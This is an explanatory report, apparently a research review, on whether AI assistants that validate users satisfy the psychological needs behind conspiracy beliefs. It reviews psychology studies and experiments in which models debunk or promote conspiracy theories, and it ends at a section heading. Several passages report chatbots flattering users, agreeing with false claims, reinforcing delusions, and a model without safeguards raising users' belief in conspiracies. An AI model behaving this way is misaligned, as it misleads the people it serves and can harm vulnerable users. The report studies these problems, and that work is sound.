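# Which psychological needs behind conspiracy belief are satisfied by validating AI assistants

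## Conspiracy beliefs, psychological needs and validating assistants

A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret, harmful plot of a powerful group. Psychologists have proposed that people adopt and keep such theories partly because the theories seem likely to meet psychological needs, which are lasting desires for things such as certainty, control or a good opinion of oneself. AI assistants, which are chatbots built on large language models, will discuss a conspiracy theory for as long as the user likes, and they often agree with or flatter the user. If the proposal is right, those replies may serve the same needs as the theory.

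The charge that assistants feed conspiracy beliefs has some experimental support. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five language models to sound friendlier and more empathetic. The friendlier versions had an error rate 5.4 percentage points higher on a test of whether models resist promoting conspiracy theories. But assistants have also reduced conspiracy beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had believers discuss their theory with a model that argued against it with evidence. Belief fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports a newer demonstration that chatbots can counter emerging theories.

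In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each of them to a model instructed to argue against it ("debunking") or for it ("bunking"). In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, debunking lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale and bunking raised it by 13.6. That experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, but the ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions. A later model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to argue for the theories. The same model can therefore strengthen or weaken a conspiracy belief, depending on what its replies contain. Whether psychological needs play a part is a separate question and harder to test.

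### Theories, beliefs and delusions

*The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka, 2017) defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation that attributes an important event to a secret plot by a powerful and malevolent group. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues define it as a claim that two or more actors coordinated in secret on a matter of public interest that is not public knowledge. Neither definition requires the theory to be false. Politicians and companies do sometimes conspire, as the Watergate cover-up showed, and Douglas and colleagues point out that conspiracy theories help to bring such misdeeds to light. Still, most of the theories in these experiments are poor ones. An automated fact-check of the claims that participants brought to Costello, Pelrine and colleagues rated 91% false and 2% true.

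Conspiracy belief is how strongly a person believes a particular conspiracy theory, and researchers usually ask for a rating from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). One participant in the bunking experiments initially gave a rating of 49 to the claim that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. The rating rose to 99 after the model argued for the claim, then fell to 10 after a second, corrective conversation. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and the average change was far smaller. Conspiracy mentality is broader and refers to a person's general readiness to explain events by conspiracies. Someone can be sure that one assassination was a plot but otherwise accept official accounts.

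An invented example can help distinguish these notions. A town's only hospital closes, and a resident tells an AI assistant that the hospital's owners and the state secretly agreed to empty the town. This is a conspiracy theory about one event, and the resident might rate it at 70. It could be true, or it could be half true if the owners and state officials met in private and agreed on the closure for financial reasons, with no plan for the town.

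The resident's idea is a conspiracy belief rather than a delusion. Psychiatrists use "delusion" for a fixed false belief, often about the believer and shared with nobody, which they study as a symptom of illness. The hospital theory concerns a public event, and many of his neighbors may believe it too. Conspiracy beliefs are common. In surveys that Douglas and colleagues cite, over half of Americans believed that Lee Harvey Oswald did not act alone in killing President Kennedy. The resident's idea would look more like a delusion if he became certain that the owners had closed the hospital to punish him personally, and no neighbor or document could change his mind.

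The distinction matters because much of the alarm about validating chatbots comes from cases of delusion. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, describes an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional beliefs. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that such cases involve a feedback loop in which the chatbot affirms a belief, the user returns with a stronger version, and that version becomes part of the conversation and shapes the next reply. In 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work, they found that paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. But GPT-4o-mini played both parts, so the simulations didn't measure changes in any person's beliefs. Dohnány and colleagues also note that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs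 on very little evidence. The loop could well affect the hospital resident too, but we can't infer how strongly from its effect on psychiatric patients.

### The needs in question

Four needs recur in the literature. People want firm answers and dislike open questions, which psychologists call the need for closure. They want to feel safe and have some control over what happens to them. Many want to see themselves as different from most people and better informed, which is known as the need for uniqueness. People also want to be proud of their groups, and this can develop into collective narcissism, the belief that one's group is exceptional and does not get the recognition it deserves. Douglas and colleagues classify such needs as epistemic, existential or social, with social needs covering both the self and the group.

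The hospital theory could appeal to every one of these needs. It replaces a muddle of budgets and staffing with a single reason and gives the resident particular people to watch. It also lets the resident feel like someone who saw through the official story, and makes a shrinking town into one that somebody thought worth destroying. But this is only a possible explanation of why the theory might appeal, and one could give a similar explanation for almost any belief.

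### Four parts of a validating reply

Validation means a reply that affirms the user. The word covers at least four different things an assistant can do, and in the hospital conversation they would look like this:

- It agrees with the claim: yes, the owners and the state made a deal.
- It praises the person: few people would have noticed the pattern.
- It endorses the feeling: anger makes sense when the nearest emergency room is suddenly an hour away.
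- It supplies supporting material: a list of other towns where a hospital closed and developers then bought the land, with no mention of the towns where nothing of the kind happened.

These kinds of validation can occur separately. An assistant can call the question sharp and then explain that the accounts show ten years of losses. It can acknowledge the anger without taking a view on the deal. It can also produce the list of towns without expressing agreement or praise, which may be the easiest kind of validation to overlook because it looks like research.

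*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes affirming an emotion, as in "I understand why you feel that way", from evaluating the user, as in "That is a brilliant insight". It also reports that excessive praise, meaning praise beyond what the user's contribution deserved, depends heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 41.9% of its replies to moral reasoning and in 0.3% of its replies to chemistry questions. A theory about the motives of hospital owners is presumably closer to moral reasoning than to chemistry.

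Agreement and praise can also be adjusted separately inside a model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) used sums and simple factual questions that a model could already answer correctly. They varied whether the user's stated answer was right and whether the reply contained praise. For each behavior, they calculated a direction in the model's activation space by taking the average activations over examples that showed the behavior and subtracting the average over those that did not. Adding the direction for false agreement while the model was answering made it endorse more wrong answers but hardly changed how often it praised. Adding the direction for praise increased praise with little effect on false agreement. A developer could therefore stop a model from agreeing with errors and still leave the flattery in place. The experiment covers only two of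 the four parts, and results from sums and simple factual questions may not carry over to conspiracy theories.

The experiment on the fourth part comes from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), in which people guessed the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. One group's chatbot was instructed to offer further examples that fitted whatever rule the person had guessed, so it might offer 8, 10, 12 to someone who guessed "increases by 2". Another group's chatbot was instructed to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, but not told which examples to pick. The real rule was only that all three numbers be even. Because 8, 10, 12 fits both that rule and "increases by 2", it doesn't help the person find out whether their guess is right.

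None of the four is wrong in itself. The resident's anger may deserve acknowledgment, and if the deal was real, agreeing with the resident is accurate. Sycophancy is the narrower term for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, so judging whether a reply is sycophantic requires some idea of the facts.

### Why models lean towards agreement

Companies first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it using human judgments. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies to the same message and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict those choices, and further training pushes the assistant towards replies that the reward model scores highly. Dohnány and colleagues explain that this favors validation because being validated feels good to the rater, whether or not it serves them later.

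A slight preference among raters can be enough. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the condition under which training increases any given trait of a model's replies. Roughly, the trait grows if replies that have it earn more reward than replies that lack it. In the simplest case, where every agreeing reply earns the same reward and every correcting reply earns the same lower one, their result reduces to

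$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta \Delta},$$

where Δ is the difference in reward and β is how hard the training pushes. Suppose that raters prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time. In the usual model of such choices this corresponds to a Δ of about 0.2. With β at 5, a model that used to agree with a false claim half the time now does so about 73% of the time. A model that agreed only 1% of the time rises to less than 3%, so the push matters most where the model was wavering to begin with. (These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real assistant.)

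*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that raters' preference for agreeable replies varied across three collections of human judgments. The paper measured this preference by counting how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one and subtracting how often it was the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers whose judgments Anthropic collected, 8.6 among visitors to the public voting site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a dataset of raters from five countries. Much of the preference came from cases where agreeing was right. But on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the international raters slightly favored the less agreeable one.

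Shapira and colleagues' algebra shows why small gaps do not rule out human feedback as a cause, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found other influences. Developers increasingly use another model to rate responses. In a small test, grading instructions that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points compared with instructions that played those values down. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised it by about 7 points across 14 models, without further training. An assistant that has a record of the hospital resident's politics and grievances may therefore be more likely to agree with him than one without that record.

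Most of this evidence concerns agreement. Shapira and colleagues' condition holds for any trait that earns extra reward, so it would also cover praise, sympathy and supporting material if people like them. People do seem to like supporting material. Participants in the first bunking experiment rated the model that supported their theory as more collaborative than the debunking model, and its arguments as stronger. Training a model for one of these traits may also strengthen the others, however separable they are inside the model. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models only for warmth, yet the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when a user stated a mistaken belief. Retraining three of the models in a cold, direct style caused no comparable loss of accuracy, so the retraining process itself is unlikely to explain the errors.

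### Three claims about needs

Writers on this subject tend to conflate three claims. The first is that a need makes people more ready to believe, as when the resident accepts the theory more easily because the closure has left him feeling powerless. The second is that believing relieves the need, so he feels less powerless once he is convinced. The third is that an assistant's validation relieves the need, so he feels less powerless after the assistant tells him he is right.

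To test whether a need makes people readier to believe conspiracy theories, researchers have to change the need and then measure belief, for instance by making some people feel helpless and then asking them about a conspiracy theory. A correlation is weaker evidence, since conspiracy theories could themselves make people feel helpless. To test whether believing relieves the need, researchers have to change the belief and then measure the need. A need could draw people to conspiracy theories that don't relieve it, and Douglas and colleagues suspected that this happens, writing that for many people conspiracy belief may be "more appealing than satisfying".

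The claim about assistants needs its own experiment. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to a validating assistant or to one that is equally attentive but does not validate, and measure their sense of control, certainty or specialness before and after. The attentive comparison matters because an hour of patient conversation might soothe the resident whatever the assistant told him about the hospital. If he felt better, varying the four parts one at a time would show which was responsible. The researchers would also have to measure again some weeks later, since relief that fades by morning could be what brings him back to the assistant.

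A rise in belief does not show that an assistant has satisfied any of these needs. The bunking model raised belief by 13.6 points, but it did so with a stream of apparent facts, and people may have found those facts convincing. An assistant could also convince the resident completely that the plot was real and leave him more frightened than before. Nor does an assistant have to strengthen a belief to satisfy a need, since praise could make the resident feel special even if he ended the evening doubting his theory.

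## The view that conspiracy beliefs serve psychological needs

Many psychologists think people believe conspiracy theories partly because of what they hope to get from believing. Shauna Bowes, a clinical psychologist, told the news site ScienceAlert that believers are not all simple-minded or mentally unwell, and that many turn to conspiracy theories "to fulfill deprived motivational needs". On this view, the hospital resident's theory is a response to his situation, which an assistant doesn't change by correcting his facts.

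The view has some attractive features. Conspiracy theories tend to spread after terrorist attacks, economic crises and epidemics, when many people are frightened and confused at once. Douglas and colleagues also cite findings that people on the losing side of a political contest are more likely to believe them, as are members of groups with low income or status. Losing an election doesn't deprive anyone of information, but it does cost them influence and standing. (People who have lost out may also have better grounds for suspicion, so the pattern doesn't settle the matter.)

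### Three kinds of motive

The usual framework, by Douglas and colleagues, divides the motives for conspiracy belief into epistemic, existential and social ones. They took these categories from system-justification theory, which concerns why people defend the social order they live under. For each category, they suggest why a conspiracy theory might attract someone more than an ordinary explanation would.

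Epistemic motives include the wish to understand events and to be certain about them. A conspiracy theory suits the wish for certainty because believers can dismiss counterevidence by saying that conspirators would hide their tracks and spread false information. If the hospital's accounts show ten years of losses, the resident can say that the owners falsified them. This is a defect by scientific standards, because no finding could then count against the theory. Douglas and colleagues conclude that conspiracy theories may satisfy one epistemic motive while undermining another, by protecting a person's certainty but making them less likely to be right.

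Existential motives are the desires for safety and control. Someone with no say in the hospital's closure can at least reject the official account and feel that they have a better one. Believing they know who the culprits are may also make the danger seem more manageable. Luisa Liekefett, a psychologist writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, adds that if a small group runs the world, then at least someone can control it. Some people may find that less frightening than a world where terrible things happen by accident.

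Social motives concern how people see themselves and their group. If residents believe the owners plotted against the town, they can blame its decline on sabotage and still see themselves as competent and decent. Douglas and colleagues therefore expect conspiracy theories to appeal most to people who feel that their own or their group's standing is under threat.

The psychologist Jan-Willem van Prooijen has proposed benefits of another kind. *The entertainment value of conspiracy theories* addresses the puzzle of why large numbers of ordinary, well-functioning citizens believe conspiracy theories when these seem to be bad for people's well-being. According to Granados Samayoa, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Is there anything good about conspiracy beliefs?*, van Prooijen accepts that there is no good evidence that the beliefs satisfy basic needs or relieve threats, but suggests that they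 may still provide entertainment and a sense of purpose. The resident who spends his evenings comparing land purchases may be as anxious as ever, but he has a mystery to solve and something to do about it, which a survey about anxiety would miss. An assistant that keeps producing new clues could plausibly provide a good deal of both entertainment and purpose.

### How strongly needs and beliefs go together

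Two large meta-analyses have looked for the links that this framework implies. *The Conspiratorial Mind* (Bowes, Costello and Tasimi, 2023) combined 170 studies with 158,473 participants and examined 52 motives and personality traits. *Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) combined 279 studies with 137,406 participants and focused on motives. Both included measures of belief in particular theories and of conspiracy mentality.

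Biddlestone and colleagues found that all three kinds of motive were associated with stronger conspiracy belief. The average correlations were 0.14 for epistemic motives, 0.16 for existential motives and 0.16 for social motives, and they did not differ significantly. By the paper's benchmarks, a correlation of 0.10 is small, 0.20 is medium and 0.30 is large.

It may help to turn these figures into numbers of people. Suppose that we pick out everyone whose need is above the median. If needs and beliefs follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the share of this group whose conspiracy belief is also above the median is

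$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi},$$

where r is the correlation. With no correlation the share is 50%. With a correlation of 0.16 it is about 55%. Needs at this strength would be of little use for picking out believers in a crowd. They could still matter across a population, in the way that a small average effect of income on voting can matter in a close election.

Some narrower measures did better. The table compares them. Its last three rows use figures from Bowes and colleagues, as quoted by Biddlestone and colleagues.

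| What researchers measured | Correlation with conspiracy belief | Share of high scorers with above-median belief | Meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic motives, pooled | 0.14 | 54% | Biddlestone and colleagues |
| Existential motives, pooled | 0.16 | 55% | Biddlestone and colleagues |
| Social motives, pooled | 0.16 | 55% | Biddlestone and colleagues |
| Low self-esteem | 0.10 (not significant) | 53% | Biddlestone and colleagues |
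| Low cognitive ability | 0.16 | 55% | Bowes and colleagues |
| Collective narcissism | 0.34 | 61% | Bowes and colleagues |
| Seeing the world as dangerous | 0.39 | 63% | Bowes and colleagues |

The largest correlation in the table, 0.39 between conspiracy belief and belief in a dangerous world, is the hardest to interpret because the two questionnaires partly measure the same opinion. Anyone who thinks that powerful people secretly harm the public already thinks that the world is dangerous, at least in that respect. The correlation therefore doesn't show that believers have a frustrated need for safety. Something similar may apply to collective narcissism, because a person who thinks that the world undervalues their group already has a grievance that a conspiracy theory could explain.

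The pooled categories have the opposite problem of combining too many different things. Biddlestone and colleagues count low cognitive ability under epistemic motives, reasoning that people who find critical thinking difficult are more likely to have their wish for understanding frustrated. That may be so, but a low score on a vocabulary test does not measure a desire, and its correlation with conspiracy belief could equally mean that believers have trouble judging evidence. Bowes and colleagues warn that pooling can hide differences between individual motives. They point to an early version of the synthesis by Biddlestone and colleagues, in which motives about one's group had a small positive correlation with conspiracy belief on average. Correlations within that category ranged from small and negative, for weak identification with one's group, to large and positive, for the sense that one's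 group is a victim.

Results also varied a great deal from study to study. For each of the three kinds of motive, Biddlestone and colleagues estimated that the standard deviation of the true correlations was larger than the average correlation, or slightly smaller once they removed outliers. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, roughly one in six would be below zero, meaning that in some settings people with more of a supposed need would believe conspiracy theories less.

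Needs also overlap, and few studies measure many of them in the same people. *The usual suspects* (Gligorić, Moreira da Silva and colleagues, 2021) measured need for closure, desire for control, need for uniqueness, narcissism, spirituality and several thinking styles in 354 participants. Many of these correlated with conspiracy belief individually. In a statistical model that included them all, belief was consistently predicted only by narcissism, low analytical thinking and one component of spirituality, which covers things like a felt relationship with a higher power. The sample was young, highly educated and recruited through students' social media, so this is weak evidence that the other needs don't matter. But it does suggest that the separate correlations shouldn't be added up as if each need contributed independently.

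These findings don't establish causation. Pilch, Turska-Kawa and colleagues (2023), in *Contemporary trends in psychological research on conspiracy beliefs*, reviewed 417 studies from 2018 to 2021. Of these, 71.2% measured everything at a single point in time, 23.3% were experiments, and only 5.5% followed people over time. In the experiments that Biddlestone and colleagues pooled, the links remained significant but were weaker than in surveys. So there is some experimental evidence that needs push people towards conspiracy theories, but the effect looks small.

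### Does believing relieve the need?

Even if the resident adopted his theory because he felt powerless, it may not have made him feel any less so. Douglas and colleagues called conspiracy theories more appealing than satisfying, but they relied mostly on experiments in which people read a persuasive case for a conspiracy theory and then reported feeling less certain or less in control. These experiments are weak tests of whether belief brings relief, because someone who reads about a plot for ten minutes hears the bad news without necessarily coming to believe it, let alone building a life around it.

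Douglas and colleagues note another problem, which is that the participants were mostly students and members of survey panels, who were not especially threatened and had no great need for relief. Conspiracy theories might do more for people who already feel shut out of society and who find company and a shared outlook among other believers. One experiment they mention offers some support for this. Participants became less satisfied with the status quo after encountering a threat to the legitimacy of their social system, but not if they also encountered conspiracy theories. Perhaps people find it easier to think well of a system when they can blame its failings on a few villains.

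Longitudinal studies, which question the same people repeatedly, come closer to the question. The best of them compare each person with their own average. In simplified form, the analysis estimates

$$\text{control}_{t+1} = a \cdot \text{control}_t + b \cdot \text{belief}_t + \text{error},$$

where each quantity is a person's deviation from their own usual level. A positive b would mean that when people believe more than they usually do, they later feel more in control than they usually do, as we would expect if believing brings relief. A negative b would mean that they later feel less in control. Because each person serves as their own comparison, lifelong differences between anxious and relaxed people can't produce the result.

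*Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* (Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of this kind. It used four annual waves of a New Zealand survey, from 2019 to 2022, with 55,269 respondents. Respondents answered questions about control, belonging, self-esteem and meaning in life, though only three waves covered control. The study measured conspiracy belief with one statement, that the official version of major world events "often hides the truth". In this report's terms, that is closer to conspiracy mentality than to belief in a particular theory.

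People who generally felt less satisfied on any of the four needs generally agreed more with the statement. The changes within individuals were much smaller:

- After a year in which people felt less in control than usual, their conspiracy belief was slightly higher than usual. The same held, even more faintly, for belonging.
- After a year in which people found more meaning in life than usual, their conspiracy belief was also slightly higher, which is the reverse of what the needs view would suggest.
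- After a year in which people believed more than usual, they felt slightly less in control. Their belonging, self-esteem and sense of meaning did not change detectably.

The estimated b for control was −0.04. Both scales ran from 1 to 7, so someone whose belief was one point above their own average would be expected to feel 0.04 points less in control a year later, a change too small to notice. More importantly, none of the four needs showed a gain, even in a sample this large. The result for meaning also bears on van Prooijen's suggestion about purpose, because one item measured whether respondents felt their lives had a clear sense of purpose. But if the resident feels better for a week after each new discovery, an annual survey will probably miss it.

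Liekefett and colleagues Oliver Christ and Julia Becker surveyed people at shorter intervals in two German studies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each study questioned participants four times. The first began with 405 people in March 2020 and surveyed them every two weeks. The second began with 1,012 people, who resembled the adult population in age, gender, education and region, and surveyed them every four months. Both studies measured conspiracy mentality and three kinds of distress: symptoms of anxiety, "uncertainty aversion" (distress at not knowing what will happen) and "existential threat" (the feeling of being in danger).

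In the two-week study, a rise in conspiracy mentality preceded a rise in all three kinds of distress. When people's conspiracy mentality was one point above their own usual level, their anxiety was later 0.37 points above its usual level, their uncertainty aversion 0.30 points and their sense of existential threat 0.24 points. The four-month study found no such effects in either direction. In the article for SPSP, Liekefett concludes that the beliefs probably don't help with these feelings, and that more research is needed on whether they do harm. That caution seems right, because the harmful effect appeared only in the smaller of the two studies. It also appeared in the first weeks of the pandemic, when frightening news could have made people suspicious one week and anxious the next.

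The same two studies give little support to the idea that distress leads to conspiracy beliefs. In the two-week study, none of the three kinds of distress predicted a later rise in conspiracy mentality, and in the four-month study only uncertainty aversion did, weakly. But in both studies, a rise in conspiracy mentality tended to be followed by another. *All you'll feel is doom and gloom (2025)*, another longitudinal study, reports that conspiracy beliefs may be increasingly associated with gloomier views of the economy, which gives little reason to think that the beliefs bring relief.

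The best evidence on the other side comes from Granados Samayoa and colleagues. They argue that earlier studies missed the benefits because hardship both pushes people towards conspiracy theories and makes them miserable, so believers would look worse off than other people even if their beliefs were helping. A general readiness to see plots everywhere, called conspiracy mentality, might hide the benefits in a similar way. They say the fair comparison is between people with the same hardship and conspiracy mentality who differ in how strongly they believe a particular theory.

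Among 441 Americans surveyed in June 2020, belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories had no clear relation to stress until the researchers adjusted for financial losses and conspiracy mentality. After that adjustment, stronger believers reported less stress (a standardized coefficient of −0.24). In a second dataset, 712 people in Britain rated two claims about the virus in the spring of 2020. Those who believed the claims more strongly were somewhat more contented in July (a coefficient of 0.14 after the same adjustments). This difference had disappeared by the following spring, and stronger believers did not have fewer symptoms of anxiety or depression at either point.

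This argument is reasonable, but the data support it only weakly. One of the two claims in the British study was that the coronavirus is no more dangerous than the common flu. A person who believes that has less to fear, whether or not they suspect a plot, so their contentment may have nothing to do with conspiracy. In the American study, belief in the COVID-19 theories and conspiracy mentality correlated at 0.71, so rather few people were high on one and low on the other. That study also took all its measurements at once, so calmer people may have found it easier to think that the authorities were exaggerating. Granados Samayoa and colleagues themselves say that only experiments could establish a causal effect. For now, it remains possible that conspiracy beliefs briefly lift people's mood, but lasting relief looks unlikely.

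### Keeping a belief for a promise it does not fulfil

Supporters of the needs view reply to these findings that a person can turn to a conspiracy theory in the hope of meeting a need, and keep the theory even though the need is never met. Douglas and colleagues similarly describe conspiracy belief as a possibly self-defeating form of motivated thinking. The resident feels powerless and expects that knowing the truth about the hospital will help. Each discovery makes the enemy seem more powerful, but he concludes that he hasn't yet found the whole truth.

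The reply is psychologically plausible and reconciles the view with the missing relief. It also suggests a loop, in which the belief makes the need worse and the worsened need strengthens the belief. The New Zealand results allow a rough estimate of the loop's strength. Albath and colleagues found links in both directions for control, with standardized sizes of 0.05 from belief to lower control and 0.04 from lower control to belief. Multiplying these gives the effect of one full loop, so a rise of one standard deviation in belief would lead to a further rise of 0.002 standard deviations two years later. The effect could add up to more if the loop repeated daily, but nobody has measured that. The German studies each found at most half of the loop, since distress followed belief in the two-week study and belief followed uncertainty aversion in the four-month study.

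The reply also means that studies of relief can no longer test the view, since finding relief would support it and finding none would not count against it. Supporters then have to rely on the claim that needs make people readier to believe, where the experimental effects are small. They can also draw on the University of Kent's *Unmet needs increase susceptibility to believing in conspiracy theories*, a press statement about the meta-analysis, in which Mikey Biddlestone suggests that conspiracy theories may be less appealing to people who can meet their needs in other ways. Researchers could test this directly by meeting the need another way and seeing whether the belief weakens. If it didn't, that would count against the view even if its supporters no longer claimed that conspiracy beliefs bring relief.

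### What the view predicts for AI assistants

If psychological needs sustain a conspiracy belief, an assistant that validates the believer should strengthen it. That alone is a weak test of the view, because almost any theory of belief predicts that an hour of one-sided evidence will make people more confident. The view differs from other theories in what it predicts about validation that contains no evidence. Telling the resident that few people would have noticed the pattern gives him no new reason to think that the owners made a deal. But if the wish to feel special partly sustains his belief, the compliment should still strengthen it, and the effect should be larger in people who have a stronger wish to feel special. Needs and beliefs correlate at around 0.16, so an experiment would probably need many participants to detect this difference.

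If people hold conspiracy beliefs mainly because the beliefs meet psychological needs, facts should mostly fail to change their minds. Evidence about the hospital's finances doesn't make the resident safer or restore his pride in the town, so he has a motive to explain it away, and his theory gives him a way to do it. Douglas and colleagues don't hold this strict version of the view. They list missing information and poor critical thinking alongside motives as possible causes of conspiracy belief, and someone who believes because they lack information could change their mind when they get it. In the debunking dialogues of Costello, Pennycook and Rand, evidence lowered belief and the effect was still there two months later, which casts some doubt on the strict version.

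A supporter of the stricter version could answer that the need remains after the belief is gone. A resident who gives up his theory about the hospital still lives an hour from an emergency room and still has no say in the matter. On this view, he would drift back to the theory or adopt another that meets the same need, perhaps that the county is poisoning the wells to drive people out. To test this, researchers would have to follow people for some months after a successful debunking and ask about new theories and conspiracy mentality as well as the original belief. New theories would support the stricter version only if people who had lost a belief took them up more often than comparable people who had kept theirs.

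If Biddlestone's suggestion about alternatives is right, an assistant might weaken the resident's belief without discussing the plot, by helping him organize a rota of drivers for medical appointments or write to the state health department. Either would give him some real control. By the same reasoning, even sympathy and praise could weaken his belief if they gave him what he had been hoping to get from the theory.

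The needs view therefore supports two opposite predictions, that flattery from an assistant could reinforce a conspiracy belief or that it could make the belief easier to give up. Which happens may depend on what the assistant praises. If it praises the resident for seeing through the official story, he has to keep believing the theory to deserve the praise. But he can give up the theory and still deserve praise for the effort he makes for his neighbors.

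## The view that believers have not met good counterevidence

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand argue that people are generally willing to change their minds when they see compelling evidence, and that conspiracy beliefs last partly because believers seldom see evidence that answers their own reasons. Plenty of people may have told the hospital resident that his theory is nonsense, but it is less likely that anyone has explained, one by one, the land purchases that convinced him.

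On this view, ordinary rebuttals have two problems. First, committed believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them, and can list many supporting details that a skeptic can't readily answer, even if many of the details are wrong. Second, believers in the same theory rely on different evidence. One of the resident's neighbors might distrust the hospital's accounts, while another once saw the owners at dinner with a state official, and a leaflet about the accounts wouldn't persuade the second neighbor. A large language model can discuss almost any theory in detail and respond to whatever a particular person finds convincing, so it allows a fairer test of whether evidence changes believers' minds.

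On this view, the poor record of earlier attempts to counter conspiracy theories is weak evidence about believers. The three researchers cite a meta-analysis of 273 results in which such attempts had an average effect of only 0.16 standard deviations. Many of those attempts tested arguments on people who may not have believed the theory.

### Eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo

The first experiment ran in January 2024. American participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, such as the claim that a film studio staged the moon landings. They then described, in their own words, a theory they found credible and the evidence that led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one neutral sentence, which the participant rated from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people who had described a genuine conspiracy theory and rated an accurate summary of it at 50 or more.

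The researchers randomly assigned about 60% of participants to a debunking dialogue. The others talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. For the debunking dialogue, the researchers gave the model the participant's theory, reasons and rating, and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the participant to stop believing the theory. If the resident had taken part, the model's first reply would have addressed the land purchases he had listed, perhaps by explaining who usually buys land near a closed hospital and why.

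Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The three rounds took 8.4 minutes on average, and participants then rated the sentence again. The researchers asked them to rate it again 10 days and two months later.

A second experiment, in February and March, dropped the opening list of 15 theories in case it had nudged people into claiming a conspiracy belief. It also blocked pasting, so participants couldn't easily have a chatbot write their answers. It had no follow-ups, but it measured how participants intended to behave towards other believers.

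### A fall of about a fifth, and a correction

In the original analysis, belief fell by 21% after the debunking dialogues in the first experiment, from an average rating of about 84 to about 66, and by 19% in the second. It fell by 1% and 3% after the control conversations.

These figures later needed correcting. In February 2026 the paper won a major prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, the journal where the paper appeared. In May the authors told the journal that they had found problems, and in June it published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers while editors look into a paper. Phelan gives two causes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The analysis code had not applied the screening criteria as the paper described, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset.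 These problems made some of the paper's exact values hard to reproduce. The counts in the accepted manuscript are also hard to reconcile, since it reports 2,190 believers in total but gives samples of 774 and 1,553, which add up to 2,327.

Costello and colleagues released corrected data on September 29, 2026. In the corrected data, 748 people passed the screening in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and the primary analyses cover the 2,044 who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. Belief still fell by about 20% on average, and the effect still lasted two months. *Science* was still evaluating the corrected results in June, but the researchers describe the September tables as final and have prepared replacement supplementary materials, which suggests that the journal has accepted the correction or soon will.

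The errors seem to concern record-keeping more than substance, though most of the reassurance comes from the authors. However, Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. His remark to the reporter was brief and gave no figures, but new experiments are a better check than reanalyzing the same data.

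The table gives the original estimates for everyone and for some groups one might expect to be stubborn. These estimates predate the correction, so the exact values may have changed.

| Group | Fall in belief compared with control (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All participants, first experiment | 16.8 | 13.8 to 19.7 |
| All participants, second experiment | 12.3 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
| Theories about COVID-19 | 11.8 | 7.0 to 16.6 |
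| Theories about fraud in the 2020 US election | 10.6 | 5.5 to 15.7 |
| Top tenth in general belief in conspiracy theories | 9.1 | 2.7 to 15.4 |
| Theory of the highest importance to the person's worldview | 5.8 | 0.3 to 11.4 |

The dialogues therefore had some effect even on entrenched believers, but a smaller one. Among people whose theory mattered most to them, belief fell less than half as much as average, and the interval almost reaches zero. People who trusted AI and public institutions more also changed their minds more.

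A later experiment is more encouraging about committed believers. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud and had a model fact-check each person's particular claim. Belief fell most among the strongest deniers. This may be partly because people who start near the top of a scale have further to fall, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that strong believers cannot be persuaded.

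There is also some evidence that the dialogues worked best where the facts most contradicted the belief. In the second experiment of 2024, belief fell by 16.3 points for the theories that GPT-4 Turbo rated as most implausible, but by only 5.5 points for theories one step from the plausible end of the scale, a drop that could be due to chance. A few participants, 1.2%, named a conspiracy that had really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. Their belief did not fall on average, though the group was far too small for a precise estimate. An outside fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. If the model had simply worn people down, the truth of a theory should have made less difference.

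### Did the belief come back, or another take its place?

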